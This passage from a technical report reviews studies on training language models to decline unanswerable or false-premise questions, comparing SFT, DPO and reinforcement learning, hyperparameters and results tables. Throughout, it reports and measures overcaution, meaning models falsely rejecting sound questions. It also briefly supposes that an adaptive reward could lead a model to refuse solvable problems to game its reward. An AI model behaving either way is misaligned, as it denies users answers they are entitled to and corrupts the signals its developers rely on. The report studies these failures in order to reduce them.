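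The 33-point improvement probably overstates what DPO adds to well-tuned SFT. Sun and colleagues could adjust the proportion of "I don't know" examples in the training data, and presumably chose it to suit the full method. With fewer of these examples, SFT alone might have made far fewer false rejections. They also ran this ablation on only one of their three models, and trained on the SFT and DPO losses together, whereas most developers finish SFT before starting DPO.

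A further ablation supports using the model's own mistakes as rejected responses. When Sun and colleagues dropped all the wrong answers from the pairs, correct rejections fell from 65% to 39%. Some of that fall may have occurred because removing those pairs also left fewer examples in which "I don't know" was the chosen response.

### SFT and DPO head to head

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO on unanswerable questions about images. In one example, the model is shown elephants walking over rocky ground near water and asked how they keep warm in the snowy tundra. Other questions need information from outside the picture, refer vaguely to "the thing behind them", or ask for a philosophical opinion.

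Zhu and colleagues trained three open models on 5,000 pairs about such questions, mixed with 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, an existing preference dataset for image models. The test consisted of 1,320 unanswerable questions. GPT-4o rated the models' reasons for rejecting questions, and the helpfulness of all their responses, from 1 to 10. MMMU is a separate multiple-choice test of college-level questions with images.

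| Model | Training | Rejected | Reasons | Helpfulness | MMMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 28.9% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 50.9% |
| | SFT | 98.9% | 3.1 | 7.0 | 49.8% |
| | DPO | 83.0% | 6.2 | 6.9 | 50.6% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | None | 13.1% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 53.2% |
| | SFT | 95.7% | 3.3 | 7.0 | 51.4% |
| | DPO | 96.9% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 52.6% |
| InternVL2.5 2B | None | 14.3% | 6.5 | 5.7 | 42.3% |
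| | SFT | 98.7% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 41.4% |
| | DPO | 89.5% | 6.8 | 4.7 | 42.2% |

SFT rejected more questions than DPO in two of the three models and slightly fewer in the third. Its rejection rate was 96–99%, so a preference stage could add almost nothing to it. DPO lowered MMMU scores by about one point less than SFT did. It also received much better ratings for its reasons, but lower ratings for helpfulness.

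The ratings for reasons are hard to believe. Scores of 1 to 3 are meant for rejections with no explanation, and the SFT models scored close to that range. Yet all four SFT responses that Zhu and colleagues print explain the problem in detail, usually at greater length than the DPO responses. Either these examples are atypical or GPT-4o did not apply the scale as intended.

The larger problem is that the test has no answerable questions of the same kind, and MMMU might not reveal over-rejection because its multiple-choice format differs so much from the training data. Also, a quarter of the test questions are subjective or philosophical. If someone asks whether a photograph of a lone giraffe prompts reflection on the search for belonging, many people would rather have a thoughtful reply than a rejection.

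In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the models only on questions about ordinary photographs and tested them on images from another dataset. After DPO, the Qwen model rejected 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its MMMU score fell from 51% to 17%. That is probably worse than random guessing, so the model was presumably rejecting sound questions or otherwise failing to pick an option. The same model had kept its MMMU score after DPO in the main experiment, which suggests that fairly small changes in the data can greatly affect the outcome. Zhu and colleagues did not run SFT in the second experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have been safer.

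Zhu and colleagues also tried SimPO and ORPO, two relatives of DPO that need no reference model. In the second experiment, the Qwen model trained with SimPO rejected 98.5% of the unanswerable questions and kept its MMMU score at 51%. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, produced results much like those of SFT. Every method started from the released chat model. *MoHoBench* reports no run of DPO after SFT, which would have been the natural next test.

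Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, report that DPO consistently beat SFT on medical exam questions. Their system searches the medical literature and has one model check whether the results support an answer. They trained this model on more than 17,000 examples. The good responses cite the evidence or state that there is too little of it, while the bad ones include faulty reasoning, wrong citations and needless refusals.

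However, this result is weak evidence about rejection. The three tests are multiple-choice and score only correct answers. If three rounds of searching fail to produce enough evidence, the system answers from the model's memory anyway, so the user never sees it admit that the evidence is insufficient. The headline improvements of 2.7 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 with Qwen3 8B are relative to the best standard retrieval system, so they include the effect of the repeated searches as well as the training.

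### Scoring fresh responses during training

A preference pair is fixed before training begins. If the model soon stops inventing dates for Greenwood's crossing and starts inventing ships instead, a pair about dates no longer helps much. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new responses from the model throughout training and scoring each one.

Zhai and colleagues used this approach for Abstain-R1. They took their SFT version of the small Qwen model and continued with GRPO on a mathematics dataset, drawing about 30% of the questions from its unanswerable half. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

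| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

They also trained versions with only one of the two stages. In the next table, "Longer SFT" is their supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's examples, extended to cover the reinforcement-learning questions and to run for as many steps as the reinforcement learning.

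| Training | Unanswerable questions rejected | Rejected with a correct explanation | Answerable questions falsely rejected | Answerable questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Longer SFT | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

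Adding the preference stage raised correct rejections by 16 points and false rejections by 3, and slightly improved the answers. However, the comparison favours the preference stage, because the SFT-only model was trained on far fewer questions.

Longer SFT is the better control. Compared with it, SFT followed by online reinforcement learning made the model better at solving sound questions but not at separating them from faulty ones. Longer SFT rejected and correctly explained more of the unanswerable questions, and the difference between its correct and false rejection rates was 54 points, compared with 48 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Of the answerable questions that each model attempted, the model trained with reinforcement learning got 72% right and the one with longer SFT 62%. This may be because reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions in the model's own style,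 while longer SFT had a small model imitate a much larger one.

The version without SFT shows that reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to reject questions, but not to explain why. Like DPO, it can do little to make a response more likely if the model almost never gives it.

Learning to reject unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. When Zhai and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training, the model answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, ten points more than Abstain-R1, and falsely rejected only 0.5%, but it rejected only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

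On the two benchmarks that were new to the model, the improvements over the original Qwen model were smaller. Rejections rose from 30% to 40% on Abstain-QA and from 82% to 91% on SelfAware. Neither benchmark has an SFT-only result, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### Putting a price on false rejection

A preference pair shows which of two responses is better but not by how much. Rewards can show the size of the difference, so a developer can decide how heavily to penalise a false rejection.

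Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to a question being answerable. Assume that it would answer 70% of answerable questions correctly, and that 80% of its explanations for rejecting unanswerable questions would be right. Under Zhai and colleagues' rewards, the average reward is 0.7*p* for answering and 0.86(1 − *p*) − *p* for rejecting, where 0.86 is the average reward for rejecting an unanswerable question. The two are equal at *p* = 0.34, so the model should reject only if it rates the question at least about twice as likely to be unanswerable as answerable. With no penalty for false rejection, the two are equal at *p* = 0.55, so the model should reject even some questions that it rates slightly more likely to be answerable than not.

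Removing the penalty had the predicted effect. Abstain-R1 rejected 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46%. A penalty of 0.5 gave fewer correct rejections (64%) and more false ones (23%) than the full penalty, although its results should have fallen between those for the full penalty and no penalty. Differences of a few points between these versions may therefore be due to chance.

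If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, the reward scheme gives a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1, so the model does better to guess. Kalai and colleagues criticise a weaker form of this incentive in benchmarks. It may do little harm in a mathematics dataset designed to test for missing information, but this would be a bad scheme for questions about people's birthdays.

UnsolvableRL, the training method that Peng and colleagues developed alongside UnsolvableQA, deals with this case separately. It rewards the model for solving problems within its ability, marking contradictory problems as unsolvable, and declining sound problems that are beyond it. The reward for declining is proportional to τ − *a*, where *a* is the model's current accuracy over several attempts at the problem and τ is a target accuracy.

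With τ = 0.5, for example, a model that succeeds in two of eight attempts receives a reward proportional to 0.25 for declining. If it later learns to solve the problem in six of eight, declining brings a penalty of the same size. Phi-4's data can't adapt like this, because Microsoft measured what the model knew before training and fixed the labels accordingly. However, if refusals count as failed attempts, the adaptive reward might teach the model to refuse problems it can solve, because each refusal lowers the measured accuracy and increases the reward for the next one.

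### What online training costs

With fixed pairs, a developer generates and judges the responses once, and can inspect them before training and reuse them for several runs. Each training run in *MoHoBench* took about three hours on four GPUs. Online training generates and scores a group of responses to every question during the run.

Scoring is especially hard for unanswerable questions, because a program can check a mathematical answer but not an explanation of what is missing from a problem. Zhai and colleagues scored these explanations with a second language model as large as the one they were training, at 3 billion parameters. They chose a strict judge to make it harder for the model to earn rewards with explanations that only sounded right. They list the extra computation and the careful tuning of the judge and rewards among the limitations of their method.

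Reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning can also make hallucination worse if nothing in the reward discourages it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, training that improved reasoning also made models hallucinate more often about the tools they were supposed to call, even when the training problems were purely mathematical. Hallucination also increased when models learned reasoning by imitating a stronger model, and when a built-in reasoning mode was switched on, so reinforcement learning itself is probably not the main cause.

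The preference pairs in that paper, whose chosen responses admit that a needed tool is missing, target the problem directly. The finding also means that training a model to reason after teaching it to reject questions may weaken its ability to reject them. It would be sensible to test rejection again after the reasoning stage, and to include some unanswerable questions in that stage as Zhai and colleagues did.

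A compromise that takes less compute than online reinforcement learning is to repeat DPO, sampling new responses from the updated model before each round. Phi-4's second round of DPO came close to this, since its pairs included responses from Phi-4 as well as from two GPT-4 models. It is still unclear whether repeated DPO would match online reinforcement learning on unanswerable questions. Zhai and colleagues did not train a DPO version of Abstain-R1, and their results are not directly comparable with those of *Divide-Then-Align* because the two papers used different models, questions and definitions of an unanswerable question.

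## Which hyperparameters are typical, and which of them matter?

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Published learning rates for this kind of training differ by a factor of up to 200, and papers often omit other settings. The clearest test results show that changing the share of examples that call for rejection, or the number of examples, can move the false rejection rate by more than 30 percentage points. The DPO learning rate and β may matter just as much, but the DPO papers in the next table don't report testing either.

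### Published settings

The table includes two methods that this report hasn't yet described. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed SFT with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that scores newly generated responses during training. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduced F-DPO, a version of DPO that trains more strongly on pairs in which only the rejected response contains a hallucination. F-DPO is meant to improve factual accuracy in general, not the rejection of faulty questions specifically. A dash in the table means the paper doesn't report the setting.

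| Training | Models | LoRA rank and alpha | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypoTermInstruct, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | 4–64 and 4–64 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1–4 | 32–256 | 68,856 examples |
| FAITH, SFT | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 32 and 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 256 | 11,679 science questions, half of two trivia sets |
| Phi-4, SFT | Phi-4 14B | – | 10⁻⁶ | – | – | About 8 billion tokens |
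| Phi-4, DPO | Phi-4 14B | – | – | – | – | About 250,000 pairs, then 840,000 |
| F-DPO | Seven models, 1B to 14B | LoRA, values – | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 2 per GPU, total – | 45,000 pairs |
| Divide-Then-Align, DPO with SFT | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 32 per GPU, total – | 5,000 pairs |
| FAITH, PPO | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 8 and 16 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 128 | Same questions as its SFT |

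Excluding HypoTermInstruct, which sampled its settings at random, SFT learning rates range from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and DPO learning rates from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. Every paper that reports a fixed number of epochs used two or three.

The table has no column for DPO's β because none of the three DPO papers reports its value. Sun and colleagues list a "β" of 1.0 for Divide-Then-Align, but that is the weight of their SFT loss. They call the DPO setting τ and give no value for it.

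Sun and colleagues describe a training set of 10,000 pairs for Divide-Then-Align. This report lists 5,000 because their main results are identical to those of a 5,000-pair run in their appendix.

### Which settings did anyone test?

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel ran the widest search. They drew 100 random configurations from the ranges in the table, also varying dropout (randomly switching off part of the added matrices during training) and which layers LoRA covered. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of both models with each configuration, with and without the HypoTermInstruct data. The 800 runs took about 22,000 GPU hours.

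The paper and its appendices report medians over the 100 configurations and don't break the results down by setting, so readers can't tell whether a high learning rate helped or a low rank hurt. The same configurations raised Gemma's median score on invented terms by about 25 points and Llama's by about 1 point or less, so settings that work well on one model may do little on another. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel plan to release their evaluation results, which might let someone else analyse the effect of each setting.

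Sun and colleagues tested the number of pairs, the share of pairs that call for rejection and the weights of their extra losses. Chaduvula and colleagues tested the number of pairs and the strength of F-DPO's extra push. Abdin and colleagues used an internal benchmark of skills such as coding and mathematics to help choose Phi-4's post-training settings, so those settings may suit reasoning better than rejection. The papers don't compare the other values in the table with alternatives, and the choice of three epochs looks like a convention.

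### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update, and an epoch is one pass through the data. With 10,000 pairs in batches of 64, an epoch has about 156 updates, and three epochs have about 469. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates but makes each one noisier, because it is computed from fewer pairs.

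FAITH, F-DPO and Divide-Then-Align all used versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient. The learning rate times the number of updates is therefore a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. This ceiling differs by a factor of 32,000 between the gentlest and harshest configurations that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel could have drawn (1,000 from the learning rate, 8 from the batch size and 4 from the epochs). A missing batch size makes runs hard to compare because it leaves the number of updates unknown. F-DPO's learning rate is 28 times lower than Divide-Then-Align's, but F-DPO has nine times as many pairs and may have made many more updates, so it isn't clear which had the higher ceiling.

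The use of LoRA explains some of the spread in learning rates. Developers usually choose higher rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, because the product of the added matrices starts at zero and has to grow before the model changes. FAITH uses LoRA, with an SFT learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Abdin and colleagues don't mention LoRA and presumably trained all of Phi-4's weights, at a rate 300 times lower than the model's peak pretraining rate.

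Too high a learning rate or too many epochs could make the model reject good questions too. Once it ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, further DPO updates mostly increase the probability of rejections relative to answers. Some of that increase may carry over to good questions because they resemble the faulty ones.

But in the closest test, Sun and colleagues found the most false rejections after the least training. They trained on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs for three epochs each. They don't say how many GPUs they used, so the update counts in the next table assume one.

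| Pairs | Updates | Rightly rejected | Falsely rejected | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 94 | 77% | 58% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 469 | 65% | 21% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 938 | 47% | 16% | 61% |

A likely reason is that every rejection in this dataset uses the same sentence. The model can learn the sentence quickly, but learning when to use it takes longer. Stopping training early is therefore not a safe way to prevent over-rejection, at least when all refusals share the same wording.

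Sun and colleagues suggest that noise in the larger dataset caused the weaker results with 10,000 pairs. But doubling the data at a fixed number of epochs also doubles the number of training updates, so the longer training could also be responsible. Training on 5,000 pairs for six epochs would help separate the two explanations. Each result also comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

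Chaduvula and colleagues' test has the same ambiguity, because more data also meant more updates. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model hallucinated in 5.0% of responses after training on a quarter of their data, and in 1.2% after training on either half or all of it.

### β and the strength of the push

β sets how tightly DPO holds the model to the reference model. In the DPO loss, the push on a pair falls to half its initial strength once the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has moved by 1.1/β in the right direction. That is a movement of 2.2 at β = 0.5, 11 at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. A low β therefore lets rejection become much more common than it was after SFT, on sound questions as well as faulty ones. A high β keeps the model close to its behaviour after SFT, including its mistakes. If the SFT model already rejects too many good questions, raising β will tend to preserve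 the problem.

F-DPO has a related setting, λ (lambda), which it subtracts from the movement of the gap before multiplying by β. It does this only for pairs in which the chosen response is factual and the rejected response is not. At λ = 100, the push on such a pair starts stronger than in ordinary DPO and weakens to ordinary DPO's initial strength only when the gap has moved by 100, whatever the value of β.

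Chaduvula and colleagues tried nine values of λ from 0 to 100 and found that higher values made responses more factual. They warn of diminishing returns above 100, although 100 is the highest value they list. They didn't measure false rejection, and their scoring may reward it. In one of their examples, the judge gave 9 out of 10 for factuality to a response that largely declined an unsafe request. A model that declined good questions might score well too, so this test doesn't show that a high λ is safe for rejection training.

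The weight of an added SFT loss seems to matter less than having one at all. Sun and colleagues varied the weights of their SFT and classification losses from 0.1 to 1.0, and overall accuracy stayed between roughly 56% and 64%. Removing the SFT loss reduced accuracy to 37%.

### LoRA rank and alpha

The rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices, and it limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. A rank of 4 therefore allows much simpler changes than a rank of 64. A low rank may be enough to change how often a model rejects questions, because Du and Hu made models acknowledge impossibility more often by pushing along a single direction. Learning to write good explanations as well probably needs a higher rank.

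Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suspect that LoRA's limited capacity explains some of their results. Training Llama on invented terms changed nearly all the modules they examined, and they argue that this left less capacity for following instructions. If so, the side effects should shrink as the rank rises. Comparing their runs, which covered ranks from 4 to 64, could test this, but the paper doesn't do so.

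Alpha is easy to overlook. LoRA normally multiplies its added matrices by alpha divided by the rank, so a developer who changes only the rank also changes this multiplier. Dong and colleagues kept alpha at 16 but lowered the rank from 32 for SFT to 8 for PPO, which raised the multiplier from 0.5 to 2. This increase offsets part of the drop in learning rate between the two stages.

### The share of rejection examples

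The mixture of training data deserves as much attention as the optimiser settings. Sun and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which "I don't know" was the chosen response, using 5,000 pairs each time.

| Share of "I don't know" pairs | Rightly rejected | Falsely rejected | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0% | 73% |
| 30% | 32% | 4% | 71% |
| 50% | 43% | 6% | 71% |
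| 70% | 65% | 21% | 64% |
| 90% | 66% | 37% | 43% |

Raising the share from 70% to 90% hardly changed correct rejections but increased false ones by 16 points. Sun and colleagues chose 70%, which gave the highest overall accuracy (counting right answers and right rejections equally) on a test where about a third of the questions were unanswerable. By the same measure, a share of 50% would do better where fewer than about 26% of questions are unanswerable, which is probably the case for most chatbots. A developer who considers a wrong answer worse than a false rejection might still prefer 70%.

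In other projects, the share ranged from at most about 5% in Phi-4's DPO data to half in *MoHoBench*, where Zhu and colleagues wanted to prevent both too much and too little refusal. HypoTermInstruct made up 13% of its SFT mixture (8,961 of 68,856 examples), but some of its questions are sound, so the share of actual rejections was lower.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because Phi-4 and HypoTermInstruct mixed rejection data into training for many other tasks, whereas nearly all of Divide-Then-Align's data concerned the choice between answering and admitting ignorance. A general coding example teaches the model little about which trivia questions to answer. The ratio of rejections to answers among questions of the same kind would be more useful, but it isn't reported for the large mixtures.

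The effect of a small share of rejection pairs also depends on batch size. If they make up 1% of the data, a batch of 64 pairs contains fewer than one on average, so many updates include no rejection example. At 13%, a batch contains about eight.

Developers can get a similar effect by weighting the loss, as DeIllusionLLM does with its weight of 0.6 on ordinary answers.

The share also depends on what counts as a question the model can't answer. Sun and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and apparently required all ten to be right before counting the answer as known. Dong and colleagues sampled six and required only one. If attempts were independent, a question the model gets right 80% of the time would fail the first test 89% of the time, and one it gets right 20% of the time would pass the second 74% of the time. A strict threshold may therefore train the model to reject questions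 it can usually answer, while a lenient one may encourage it to guess.

### A starting configuration

The next table gives a reasonable starting point for a model of about 8 billion parameters. It combines settings from several papers, and none of them tested the full combination.

| Setting | SFT | DPO | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA rank and alpha | 32 and 16 | 8 and 16 | FAITH, whose second stage was PPO |
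| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | FAITH; the DPO value lies between F-DPO's and Divide-Then-Align's |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | Common practice |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 | FAITH; Divide-Then-Align on one GPU |
| β | – | 0.1 | Convention, not supported by these papers |
| Added SFT loss | – | Weight 1 | Divide-Then-Align |
| Data | 9,000 examples on faulty and matching sound questions, in a mixture of about 70,000 | 5,000 pairs, half of them favouring rejection | HypoTermInstruct; Divide-Then-Align |

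The share of rejection pairs is worth adjusting first, since its effect is large and relatively well tested. The DPO learning rate should come next, followed by β. The learning rate could be tried at perhaps a third and three times its starting value. Saving a copy of the model after each epoch shows the effect of training length without extra runs.

For every version of the model, the developer should measure correct rejections of faulty questions, false rejections of closely matched sound ones, and accuracy on the sound questions. A general benchmark can show whether training has damaged other abilities. During DPO, it also helps to track the log-probability of the chosen responses on questions outside the training set. Developers should compare configurations on separate validation topics, as HypoTermInstruct allows, because choosing settings on the test questions would inflate the final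 result.

Small test sets can make chance differences between configurations look real. If a model falsely rejects 10% of 500 sound questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so a two-point improvement could be chance. With 2,000 questions, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. These margins don't include variation between training runs, so the best two or three configurations are worth repeating with different random seeds.

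A different prompt is also worth trying before another training run. When Sun and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt of a model trained with SFT alone, false rejections fell from 56% to 16%. Correct rejections also fell, from 81% to 53%, but the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly rose from 37% to 63%.

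## Does the trained model also reject questions it should answer?

The trained model usually does reject some questions it should answer, and the problem is easy to underestimate because most questions are sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and that the model rejects 90% of those and 10% of the other 950. It then rejects 45 questions correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two in three of its rejections are mistakes. If it still caught the same 45, it could reject at most 45 of the 950 sound questions (4.7%) for at least half of its rejections to be correct, and at most five for at least 90% to be correct.

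Few of the trained models described so far come close to that. Abstain-R1 rejected 20% of answerable questions, the main version of Divide-Then-Align rejected 21%, and DeIllusionLLM reported faults in about 13% of ordinary reasoning questions.

### How common are false premises?

The 5% in this example is only an illustration. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) estimates the real figure by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 13 had a false premise, roughly half the rate in CREPE. At 13%, the model above would correctly challenge 117 of every 1,000 questions and wrongly challenge 87.

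The estimate is rough. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The annotators also disagreed on about 15 questions, more than the number with a false premise. They discarded questions they couldn't judge without expert knowledge, and false premises may be more common among those.

### What weak premise checking costs

Wang and colleagues then compared ways of making five models check premises, mostly by changing the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash scored every response from 1 to 5. A response earned a 5 if it fully corrected a false premise, or if it answered a sound question normally, without needless objections.

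The next table shows how Gemini 3 Flash did without retrieved passages on Cancer-Myth, a set of physician-checked questions about cancer. The last column uses the researchers' formula to calculate the average score from these results if 13% of questions have a false premise.

| Method | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the question plainly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
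| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Look for false assumptions first | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that asking plainly works best overall, because the methods that catch more false premises do worse on sound questions. Tuning the prompt on both kinds of question (third row) is a partial exception. It produced many more corrections with little loss on sound questions, and tied with asking plainly. It did less well on CREPE, where full corrections rose from 70% to 81% but normal answers to sound questions fell from 100% to 86%.

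The weak point is fact-checking, where models reject many true assumptions. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the individual assumptions behind the Cancer-Myth questions. It recognised 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Qwen2.5 7B recognised 96% of the false ones and accepted 16% of the true ones. On simpler questions built from Wikidata, Gemini accepted 74% of true assumptions, or 76% with web search. Even 76% is too low, because a question often rests on several assumptions and is rejected if any one is judged false. At that rate, a question with three true assumptions would pass only 44% of the time if the errors were independent.

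The 33% is probably too pessimistic, though. Wang and colleagues treated every assumption from a question labelled sound as true, without checking each one. One of these assumptions is that doctors recommend ending a pregnancy as part of breast cancer treatment, which a model could reasonably doubt.

In their fine-tuning experiment, Qwen2.5 7B initially fully corrected 1% of the false premises in Cancer-Myth and answered every sound question normally. After supervised fine-tuning, it fully corrected 62% of the false premises, but it also told the user that every sound question contained a false premise.

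The training data probably explain this. The false-premise questions were about cancer, while the answerable ones were ordinary science questions, because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions. A model could fit such data by rejecting every question about cancer. Hu and colleagues largely avoided the problem with a similar method, but they trained on FalseQA, which pairs each faulty question with a sound one.

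Training on sound questions from the same source did not always work either. After SFT on both sound and false-premise questions from CREPE, Qwen still answered 92% of the sound ones normally, but it fully corrected only 13% of the false premises, down from 20%.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Its test has 700 questions that the wiki for the video game Minecraft could answer in March 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones about features the wiki documented later. The models receive five passages from the March 2025 version. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the Qwen model used for comparison, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

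Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved Trust-Align and two similar models along the existing trade-off between rejecting unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving the trade-off itself. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model about ten times as large, abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones. A model can therefore reject most unanswerable questions without rejecting so many answerable ones, although a 3-billion-parameter model may not be able to do as well.

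In the same test, models made a different mistake, rightly declining to answer but giving a false reason. One question was how much protection copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4 points, but the item is newer than the wiki pages supplied. Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so the armour would provide 0 points. Such denials made up 14% of responses to the unanswerable questions, and 32% when the models had no passages to read. The prompt included no warning that the game might have changed, and such a warning might have prevented some of the denials.

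### Comparing the model before and after training

Rejecting an answerable question loses a correct answer only if the model would otherwise have given one. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early measure of this loss, the over-conservativeness score. The score is the share of questions the original model answered correctly to which the trained model replies "I don't know".

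A second measure, the prudence score, is how often the trained model admits ignorance on questions that neither version answers correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness, so a model gets 50% whether it always declines or never does.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 trivia questions, after sampling ten answers to each. They compared three kinds of SFT data with a prompt that simply allowed the model to decline:

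| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 34% | 12.5% | 61% |
| One label per question | 48% | 9.9% | 69% |
| One label, with confidence put into words | 59% | 10.7% | 74% |
| One example per sampled answer | 68% | 15.9% | 76% |

The second and third methods treat a question as known if at least one of the ten sampled answers is right. The last method turns every sampled answer into a training example and replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know". If the model gets a question right three times in ten, that question produces three examples with the right answer and seven with "I don't know".

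The last method has the best honesty score, but it also rejects many questions it should answer. The original model answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly, so an over-conservativeness of 15.9% means that, out of every 100 test questions, the trained model declined about 12 that the original had got right. It correctly admitted ignorance on at most 18. On a different set of questions, over-conservativeness rose to 24%, so a test on familiar data can understate the problem.

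The score relies on a single response from the original model, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. If the trained model then declines to answer the same question, its refusal counts as excessive caution.

### Two ways that labels cause over-rejection

Trivia questions are usually labelled by whether the original model answers them correctly, as in Phi-4's SFT data. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace over-rejection to this labelling method.

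Nearly identical questions can receive opposite training labels. A model asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in correctly answers "Chicago". It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The first question keeps its answer in the training data and the second is labelled "I don't know", although the model represents the two almost identically. After training, the model may decline both. Zhu and colleagues call this static conflict.

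The advice to pair the Earhart question with the Greenwood question still holds, even though they also look alike and need opposite responses, because the model has some basis for treating them differently. Its training data contains a great deal about Amelia Earhart and nothing about Edgar Greenwood. The model has no such basis if it assigns equal confidence to both airports being in Chicago.

The other problem, dynamic conflict, is that labels go out of date during training. For example, the original model wrongly answers 1 when asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", so the label becomes "I don't know". Partway through training the model would correctly answer 3, but the label still trains it to decline.

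To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave to the right option then rose for 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had been below 50%. The 69% includes even small rises, so many of these questions may have remained effectively unknown to the model.

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data in four steps:

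1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Run the brief fine-tuning and measure again.
3. Discard the questions that the model usually got wrong but was starting to get right.
4. Keep the most certain of the known questions with their answers, and the least certain of the unknown ones with "I don't know".

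The third step deals with dynamic conflict and the fourth with static conflict. The fourth step would probably drop the question about the airport in Rockford, because the model is certain of its wrong answer. Dropping such questions removes the conflict, but the model then gets no training on its most confident mistakes.

The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models tested on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were trained only on TriviaQA questions.

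| Test | Training data | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| | Usual labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| | Usual labels | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| | Usual labels | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
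| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-rejection, but the model gave fewer correct answers with it than with the usual labels on two of these three tests. Across both models and all four tests in the study, correct answers fell in seven of eight comparisons. In both kinds of training data, the target answer was "I don't know" for four in five examples, so cleaner labels may have made declining easier to learn.

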